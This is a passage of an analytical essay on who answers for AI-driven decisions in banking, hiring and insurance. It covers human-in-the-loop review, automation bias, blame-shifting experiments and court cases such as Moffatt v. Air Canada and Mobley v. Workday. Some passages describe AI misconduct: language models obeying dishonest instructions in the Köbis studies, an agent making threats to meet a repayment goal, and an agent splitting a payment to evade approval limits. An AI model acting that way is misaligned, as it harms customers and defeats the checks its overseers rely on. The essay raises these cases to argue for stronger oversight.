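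Senior managers have long answered for work they couldn't do themselves. A bank's chief executive may be unable to price a complicated derivative, but has to make sure that someone competent does it and that someone else checks. The British regime requires managers to take reasonable steps, not to have full understanding or achieve perfect results. If a manager can't get enough evidence to judge whether an opaque tool is safe for a task, the reasonable step may be not to use it for that task.

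Responsibility is harder to assign when a manager takes every reasonable precaution and the model fails anyway. The manager can justify the decision, but customers have still been harmed. In August 2025 a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, proposed separating the two issues. Banks would remain liable for their customers' losses and couldn't pass accountability on to a model. Supervisors would be lenient about a first failure if the bank had proper safeguards, such as audits and incident reports, but not after repeated breaches or gross negligence. Under this scheme, customers would be compensated and the careful manager would keep their job. It is hard to decide what counts as a first failure, however, because one fault in a model can harm thousands of people before anyone notices it.

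Fear of punishment can also make managers too cautious. The Treasury Committee seems to have heard that worries about personal liability were holding back AI in some areas, and customers lose out if a rejected tool would have made fewer mistakes than staff do. But the Mills Review supports personal accountability because it may restrain firms in a technological arms race. The end of a career is harder for an executive to accept than a fine is for a firm, which can treat it as a cost of growing quickly. In the earlier example, the two rival firms rushed because other people bore most of the harm. Personal penalties give the executive who decides a stronger reason not to rush, even if the firm's share of the harm stays the same.

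### Does any of this prevent harm?

That account of how personal accountability might work is plausible, but it isn't evidence that personal accountability works. The case for model risk management is similar. The American agencies based SR 26-2 on supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. Those are reasonable grounds for guidance, but they don't measure how much harm the guidance prevents. The agencies also concede that material risk can remain after rigorous validation.

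One of the best-known failures happened at JPMorgan, which had a formal review process but lacked effective challenge. In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 came out, the bank's chief investment office began using a new model to estimate how much its portfolio might lose in a day. The bank's model reviewers had approved the model, which roughly halved the office's estimated risk. JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that staff had run it by copying data between spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided by a sum instead of the intended average, which made markets look less volatile than they were. The inquiry also found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because the office was pressing them for approval. The office went on to lose about $6 billion because of bad trades, and the model had helped to hide the danger.

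A single failure can't show how often validation works, because faults that validators catch before launch rarely make the news. Banks could publish how many serious faults their validators find before launch and how many turn up later. Researchers could also compare how often models need emergency corrections at banks just above and just below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2, if there are enough of them. Banks just above the threshold have more reason to follow the guidance, so a difference could help show whether the guidance works.

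Even good results on that measure might be weak evidence of how models affect customers. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, and their examples are financial losses, errors in accounts and poor decisions about finance and risk. If the bank wrongly refuses the van owner's £12,000 loan, it loses the interest. A bank that ranks its models by what they could cost the bank may put the model used to refuse her near the bottom, however well it follows the guidance.

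### What other firms could copy

Banks also have advantages that most firms lack. They make thousands of similar loans and usually learn within a few years whether borrowers repay. They employ people who can validate a model, and examiners can demand to see the results. The warehouse company with the hiring filter has no examiner, and it never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed. A firm that uses a language model to answer customers has no clear outcome, like a loan default, to check the answers against, so staff have to read and grade a sample of them.

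Other firms can readily adopt the parts of the banks' system that take less work. They can write down what each model is for, list the models they use, have someone without a stake in the launch look for faults, and agree in advance on when they would stop using a model. Matching the level of scrutiny to the consequences of each use keeps the work manageable. Suppose a firm has 200 uses of AI and one person needs two weeks to validate each properly. Validating all of them would take 400 weeks, or nearly nine people working for a year. If only 15 affect someone's job, money or safety, validating those would take 30 weeks.

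A model that keeps changing needs to be validated more than once. According to A&O Shearman, the Mills Review expects general-purpose models to need continuing checks because their behaviour can drift. A firm that rents a model could keep 300 past cases with answers its staff have agreed on, and test each new version from the supplier on them. The test might take minutes, but the use-case owner would still have to read every answer that changed and decide whether the new version was good enough to use.

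## Does a human reviewer make a decision accountable?

A person can read every answer that changed when there are only a few dozen. Many firms ask for far more review: a person must approve each of a model's decisions before it takes effect. The firms then treat that approval as proof that a human made the decision.

A reviewer's approval means little unless the reviewer could have withheld it. Suppose a credit officer at the van owner's bank must sign every refusal. The officer needs time to read her application, and information that the model lacks, such as her bank statements or the branch manager's note. Even an experienced officer with plenty of time can't add much if the screen shows only the score. The officer must also be competent enough to tell a quiet winter from a failing business, and have the authority to lend to someone who scored 540. The bank mustn't punish officers for using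 that authority.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has a similar test in its draft guide *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which describes meaningful oversight as people having "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene".

A bank can easily end up removing the loan officer's incentive to overrule the model. If the officer overrules a rejection and the van owner defaults, the bank has a bad loan with the officer's name on it. If the officer accepts the rejection and the van owner would have repaid, nobody finds out. Officers will therefore learn not to overrule the model, even if no rule forbids it.

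### Fourteen seconds per decision

Suppose the officer has to review 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day. That leaves 14.4 seconds for each decision, even with no breaks. If the model is wrong in 2% of cases, it makes 40 mistakes a day. If the officer catches half of them, the other 20 go out with a human signature.

Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that the officer never reverses a correct decision. If the officer reverses 1% of the 1,960 decisions that were right, that adds about 20 mistakes, and the day ends with 40, as many as there would have been without any review.

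A proper review might take six minutes, so reviewing 2,000 decisions would take 200 hours, or 25 officers working all day. The bank probably bought the model to avoid that staffing cost. One officer could instead review 80 decisions in a day. If the bank could pick 80 that contained 30 of the 40 mistakes, and the officer caught 27, only 13 would get through. But to pick them, the bank has to know where the model is likely to be wrong, and when an opaque model is wrong about seasonal traders, its output may not indicate any uncertainty.

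The bank may also struggle to tell whether its officers are reviewing anything. An officer who approves everything unread will be right 98% of the time. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests investigating staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, but a careful reviewer of an excellent model would do the same. A better test is to plant known mistakes, much as airports add images of fake weapons to the X-rays that their screeners check. If an officer catches 3 of 30 planted mistakes, the bank can estimate that the officer catches roughly 10% of similar mistakes.

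### The Cigna case

In 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said.

Cigna's system simply compared each claim with a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for each diagnosis, and flagged claims that didn't match. Anyone who could see the list could have explained a denial in one sentence. The case suggests that making a system easy to understand won't help if nobody reads the individual claims, though it isn't evidence about opaque models.

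The reviewers were qualified doctors with the formal authority to approve a claim. But according to former employees, they didn't see the patient's records, and Cigna sent them monthly scorecards showing how quickly they cleared these cases.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. Patients have since sued, and their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) repeats the 1.2-second figure as an allegation.

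Cigna let patients appeal, but it estimated in one document that only 5% would. One patient appealed twice after Cigna denied his claim for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, reasoning that the patient had no earlier record of the deficiency the test was meant to detect. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor who had the relevant expertise, and whose work Cigna did not track on a scorecard, read the patient's medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

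### Why people agree with machines

Giving reviewers more time may not be enough, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that pointed out events needing a response. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

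Experience only partly protects reviewers from an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group classified only 20% correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

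Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. All of them could consult a language model's advice on six cases, but for half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73%, and the others averaged 85%.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in hiring. They asked 528 people to choose between job applicants, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI system. With no AI, or with an unbiased one, people chose white and non-white applicants at about the same rate. When the system was severely biased, they followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. A firm that relied on such reviewers to correct a discriminatory model would mostly end up with the model's decisions.

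The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong label if correcting it took extra work. Software designers can easily create this obstacle by accident, for example by letting an officer approve a refusal with one click but requiring a written justification to reverse it.

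The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. The effect was much weaker, or absent, when experts did a task from their own job. The radiologists and doctors in the experiments above were also experts doing familiar work, but the effect on them was large, so expertise isn't a reliable protection. However, no patient's health depended on their answers, and they might be more careful at work.

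Estimates of this bias also depend on how researchers measure it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured how often people agreed with the AI, which can overstate the bias because the AI is sometimes right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where people abandon a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion. In an earlier experiment with 28 pathology experts, Rosbach and colleagues (2024) found that this happened in 7% of cases, although the AI improved the experts' estimates overall.

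Reviewers can also ignore a model's recommendations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. A reviewer who overrules the model out of habit isn't controlling it either.

### When a second opinion helps

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of how well people and AI work together. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The review is now mostly of historical interest, but this main pattern is still useful. Giving AI to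 staff will therefore often improve their decisions, while adding staff to check a model that is already better than they are may make its decisions worse.

The results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone. In one experiment on classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. People probably need to be good at a task to tell when to trust the AI. AI has improved greatly since 2023, so an ordinary reviewer probably adds accuracy on fewer tasks now.

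Reviewers may be able to do better than these experiments suggest. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies from that review and points out that most gave people no chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Teams tended to do better in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with better teamwork when participants also got this feedback, and with worse teamwork when they didn't. Because these are comparisons between different studies, something else may explain the results, and the paper calls for direct experiments. But the pattern fits the idea that people need to find out when a plausible explanation is wrong. The bank's officers rarely find out whether they were wrong to refuse an applicant.

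Reviewers help most when their mistakes differ from the model's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people's diagnoses with those of AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the errors partly cancelled out. This works only if the people form their own opinions. A bank could have its officers record a decision before they see the model's score, and send the application to a colleague if the officer and the model disagree. This takes more work than signing off on the model's decision, so the bank might do it only for loans where a wrong decision would do serious harm.

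### The moral crumple zone

If the officer misses a mistake, the bank can say that a qualified person approved the decision. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

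One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. The aircraft's speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Public accounts stressed the pilots' errors. Elish points out that automation had left pilots with less practice flying by hand, then returned control to them when flying by hand was hardest.

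A person who takes the blame for a system they barely control can still be partly at fault. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber. The driver did something wrong, but Uber had designed a job in which someone had to watch a car drive itself for hours and react within seconds. Both facts matter when deciding how to divide the blame.

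The bank's officer is in a similar position. The officer did sign 20 wrong refusals, but the head of credit decided that one person should review 2,000.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee governments' use of algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to use. An agency that couldn't justify using an algorithm without human review may get approval by promising that an official will check the results, and can then blame the official if something goes wrong.

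Green would require an agency to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed oversight works in practice. The public could review that case before the agency goes ahead. Under the same rule, the bank would test its officers on planted mistakes before launch and drop the claim of human oversight if they missed most of them.

There are good replies to this. Without its officer, the bank would send out the 20 mistakes that the officer now catches. A person can also listen to an applicant and respond to facts that the model's builders didn't expect. Green's alternative depends on people too, and a committee can approve a weak test as casually as an officer approves a refusal. These replies support keeping reviewers who demonstrably catch mistakes, but they don't justify counting a signature as a safeguard when nobody has tested the review behind it. Laws that require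 oversight, such as the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems, could encourage firms to rely on untested review.

Bagave and colleagues propose that the people involved in medical AI share accountability, partly to avoid scapegoating. They discuss the argument that a doctor can't be fully accountable for a decision made with an opaque model, because the doctor may not control the decision or be aware of its consequences. Sharing accountability is fairer to the doctor, but a hospital that says everyone is accountable without specifying who must answer for what recreates the problem of many hands.

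### What regulators said in 2026

Financial regulators have begun to doubt that a person can approve everything. In February 2026, firms told the Bank of England that the human in the loop was breaking down as AI use grew (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*). In May, officials from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board suggested that keeping overall accountability within firms mattered more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

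Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, went further in June. In her speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she told central bankers that existing frameworks were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic". She thought more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be necessary, but didn't say what they should contain. Seers (2026) described the speech as a potential shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that its existing frameworks were enough.

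The Financial Stability Board published its final guidance in October. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the board told firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The board also warned that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways, and removed its earlier advice to treat them as "synthetic employees". Removing that advice seems wise, because a manager who thinks of an agent as an employee may expect it to have an employee's common sense or fear of dismissal.

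Breeden's speech and the board's call for more oversight are compatible. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 payments a day to a firm's suppliers. The firm could require human approval only for payments above £10,000 or to a new bank account. If that covers 60 payments, one person has eight minutes for each in an eight-hour day, enough to phone the supplier. No one checks the other 1,940, so the firm needs a named person who is accountable for the choice of approval rules. It must also watch for ways around those rules, such as an agent splitting a £15,000 payment in two.

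### Do people delegate to escape blame?

Elish and Green describe blame falling on the wrong person. Experiments suggest that people sometimes hand over a decision to avoid blame.

In *Shifting the Blame*, Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012) put people into groups of four. One member could choose a fair split, with 5 points for everyone, or an unfair one, with 9 each for themselves and a partner and 1 each for the other two. That member could also let the partner choose. Afterwards, one of the other two could pay to take points away from other members of the group. When the partner chose the unfair split, the partner received most of the punishment and the person who had delegated received little. Participants seem to have expected this, since they delegated much more often when punishment was possible.

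A machine may shield people from blame even better than another person does. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl compared people who delegated a task to another person with people who delegated it to a machine. When the result harmed someone, those who had used a machine escaped punishment more easily. It is less clear that this changes people's choices. Oliver Kirchkamp and Christina Strobel (2019) had people share a decision about money with either a person or a computer. The type of partner made no difference to how responsible or guilty people felt, and had only a small, statistically insignificant effect on what they chose.

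Delegating to AI seems to make people more willing to cheat in some conditions. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people earned more for reporting higher die rolls. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they had to give a machine explicit rules for what to report, about 75% were. When they only had to set the machine's goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, they could get false reports without asking for them, and at most 16% chose complete honesty.

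Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions for language models and for human agents. People didn't consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked humans, but the models were far more likely than the human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Task-specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The gap between models and humans is one of the better arguments for keeping people involved, because an employee can refuse a dishonest order.

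### From the laboratory to the firm

These experiments leave out much of what happens in companies. The sums were small, the participants were strangers, and in the blame experiments the people handing out punishment knew who had delegated. But the van owner probably doesn't know whether an officer or a model refused her, so she will blame the bank. Customers and regulators also remember a firm's past conduct. And most firms have a simpler reason to delegate to AI, because it is cheaper, so using it isn't evidence that an executive wants to avoid blame.

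The finding about goals seems the most likely to carry over, because managers often give agents goals instead of rules. If a manager told staff to threaten customers who were behind on payments, the staff could refuse and later repeat the order to a court. The same manager could tell an agent to raise repayments by 10% and get the threats without having asked for them. A firm can make this harder by requiring managers to write down what an agent must not do, and by keeping a record of those instructions.

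Bartling and Fischbacher also suggest a fairer way to share out blame. They measure a person's responsibility by how much that person's choice raised the chance of the unfair outcome, and this measure predicted punishment better than outcomes or intentions alone. The bank could apply it to its officer by cutting the workload to 80 decisions a day for a few weeks and measuring what share of planted mistakes the officer then catches. If the share rises from half to nine in ten, the officer would have caught 36 of the 40 daily mistakes given enough time, and whoever set the workload is responsible for 16 of the 20 that now go out.

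## Can a firm say in court that the model decided?

A firm usually can't escape liability by blaming a model, though it may be able to blame a reviewer for missing the model's mistakes. A model has no money and no legal personality, so the law treats it as a tool. Firms are responsible for the harm they do with their tools, much as they are responsible for the work of their employees.

A firm cannot defend a claim for breach of contract or negligence by saying that the model decided, but it may defeat a negligence claim by showing that it was careful. A bank that breaks a contract is generally liable however careful it was. Someone who sues the bank for negligence must show that it failed to take reasonable care, and the bank can reply that it tested the model properly.

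Some US states have put the rule into statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) stops anyone who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in a civil case that it "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else. Since October 2026, Connecticut employers have been unable to defend a discrimination complaint by pointing to an automated tool, although a court may consider whether they tested it for bias, according to Brightmine's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*. These laws rule out an argument that courts were already unlikely to accept, but still allow the arguments that opacity makes easier.

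### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. While looking for flights to Toronto, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled, but linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused.

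In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt brought a claim of negligent misrepresentation against the airline in the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it was careless in making the statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

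Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced fare, so the tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

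Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The tribunal didn't need any, because Moffatt had a screenshot of the false statement and the airline's website gave the correct policy. The van owner has no comparable evidence, because her bank's website doesn't show the score she should have received.

Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly, relying on contract terms that it never produced. A firm with a prominent warning beside its chatbot might do better, since a customer's reliance on the answer must be reasonable. In 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case over false statements by ChatGPT. The journalist who had prompted the statements recognised within about an hour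 and a half that they were false.

### Is the software supplier liable too?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software. All of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

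US discrimination law applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Workday argued that it only sold software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of the case to continue. She held that a supplier can be an agent if employers hand over a job they traditionally did themselves, such as rejecting applicants, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged this.

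Lin asked Workday's lawyers about an imaginary supplier that secretly builds its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. They accepted that an employer who didn't know couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination. It seemed that nobody would be liable for it unless the supplier counted as an agent.

Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had meant to discriminate and that it was an employment agency, but she allowed a claim of *disparate impact* to proceed. Such a claim concerns practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group without a good enough business reason, whether or not anyone intended it. It suits opaque models because an applicant can make it by comparing outcomes, without having to find evidence of intent in the software. The July 2024 ruling decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could support such a claim, and no court has found Workday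 liable.

An agent normally acts under someone's control, and an employer can't easily control a model whose rules it can't see. Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* answers that employers keep the *right* to control the software even if they never exercise it, since they can reconfigure the software, audit it, overrule it or cancel the contract. That is a fair reading of agency law, but it doesn't distinguish an agent from an ordinary tool, because customers can do most of those things with any software. An employer also controls a spreadsheet it uses to filter out everyone over 40, which Lin contrasted with Workday's tools. The better distinction, which Chang also draws, is whether the employer has handed over the decision.

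Chang argues that, by that test, a recommendation that recruiters almost never overrule carries as much weight as an automatic rejection. A supplier's liability could then depend on how carefully its customers' recruiters read applications, which the supplier may not know.

### Where the Workday case stands

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. According to Chang, Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period. In 2026 the company argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive noted that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Lin disagreed and in July refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. The age claim could still fail on a later appeal.

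In June she also allowed claims under California law. She held that if Workday was an agent, it is directly liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

In the latest filings, dated November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider groups covering race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says each employer configured the software and decided whom to reject, so a court would have to examine each job separately. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

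An earlier ruling partly explains why the evidence is thin. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant records, which it had no legal right to demand from them. Some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. In November Workday pointed out that the plaintiffs' expert hadn't analysed age, because the data obtained in the case didn't include it.

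Workday may be right that nothing is wrong with its software. But the plaintiffs' main obstacle so far has been secrecy and scattered records, more than incomprehensible mathematics. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays privileged. This is sensible advice for a defendant, but it means rejected applicants may never see the best evidence on whether a tool discriminates.

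Workday also says that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. But most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Comparing rejection rates by age between the two groups would be more informative, but that requires the missing records.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

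In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, entitle refused applicants to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, failing to reach a qualifying score is expressly an insufficient reason. If the van owner had applied in Ohio, her bank couldn't have told her only that she scored 540 and needed 580.

The official commentary on the rule limits this duty. Lenders don't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. "Length of employment" and "missed payments" might be enough. The commentary suggests that lenders find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed. That works when a score is the sum of visible points for each factor, but a bank with a neural network would have to estimate each factor's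 effect with a tool such as SHAP, and a different tool might produce different reasons.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the rule, published a circular in 2022 saying that lenders can't use a model so complex that they can't give accurate reasons. A second circular, in 2023, said that lenders can't just tick the nearest reason on a sample form.

Federal agencies have since withdrawn much of their guidance. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, and an executive order that April told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, as Chang recounts. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, not from any circular, and Mobley's claim also rests on statute. The main change is in who brings the cases. Individuals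 can still sue, but they lack a regulator's power to demand records before a lawsuit begins.

In January 2026, a group of job applicants sued Eightfold, which builds AI profiles of candidates, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If the Act applies to these profiles, applicants could see them and dispute mistakes without first proving discrimination.

### Two rulings on explanations in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over significant decisions that firms make solely by automated means, including a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An applicant who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It said it made no automated decisions of this kind, because it only supplied scores to lenders.

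In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in applicants' legal protection, since the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to. Judge Lin was worried about a similar gap in the Workday case. The ruling also makes it harder to avoid the GDPR by having an officer sign refusals that are in effect determined by the score.

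In February 2025, the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, in a form an ordinary person could understand.

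A firm must explain the decision even if the model is complex, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that a firm could tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. The van owner's bank could give this kind of counterfactual explanation even for a neural network. A language model's written reasons would be riskier, since they may leave out something the model "actually applied".

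Trade secrets don't automatically excuse the firm either. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the customer's rights against the firm's and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't decide this in advance for every case. Under Connecticut's more lenient new law, firms don't have to reveal trade secrets, but an employer that withholds information for this reason must say so, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5*.

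British courts may consider both European rulings but don't have to follow them.

### What the EU's AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act places duties on deployers of "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it appears to pose a serious risk. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them. It must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank would struggle to argue that an officer with 14 seconds per decision had the necessary support, even if she were competent and well trained.

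Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision relies on a high-risk system's output and significantly affects them in a way they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 applies even if a person really did make the final choice. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

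An amendment published in July 2026 postponed many of these rules, mainly because the technical standards that firms need in order to comply weren't ready, according to the law firm Cooley.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 26, for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26, for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, going by its place in the Act | 2 August 2026 |

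The date Article 86 takes effect is open to argument. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the amendment postpones sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 26 is in section 3, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply to it. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies them is in the postponed section 1, so a bank could argue that the right covers nothing until December 2027. A refused applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which already exists. The applicant's reading seems closer to the text, but a court may have to decide.

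Systems on the market by 2 December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk rules unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). However, systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A supplier therefore has a reason to launch a credit model in November 2027 instead of January 2028, and then to leave its design alone, even if an improved version would make fewer mistakes.

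### When directors are personally exposed

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee the business. Under a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious legal risks, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. In 2023 a Delaware judge held in a case about McDonald's that officers have the same duty, usually limited to their own area of responsibility. A chief AI officer who suppressed reports that a hiring filter was breaking discrimination law might be open to such a lawsuit.

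These claims rarely succeed because shareholders must show bad faith, not just poor judgement. The judge in *Caremark* called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. The claim also belongs to the company, so shareholders normally have to persuade a court that the board can't fairly decide whether to sue. Courts are also reluctant to punish directors for a business risk that went wrong. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed a claim over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds, finding that its directors had overseen the company poorly but hadn't acted in bad faith.

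One exception involved Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people in 2015. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim continue in 2019 because the board allegedly had no committee on food safety, no regular discussion of it and no procedure for hearing about problems. Discrimination law is central to a lender in a similar way to food safety for an ice cream maker. A board that discussed its credit model only as a way to save money, and had no way to hear about discrimination complaints, would resemble Blue Bell's. A board that received a yearly report on such complaints and took it seriously would probably be safe from such a claim, even if the model did discriminate.

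Any damages go to the company, so the van owner would get nothing. British regulators can act against individual managers more easily, because they only have to show that a manager failed to take reasonable steps.

### Tracing liability through design decisions

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that US courts are converging on holding AI companies responsible for their systems, by four legal routes:

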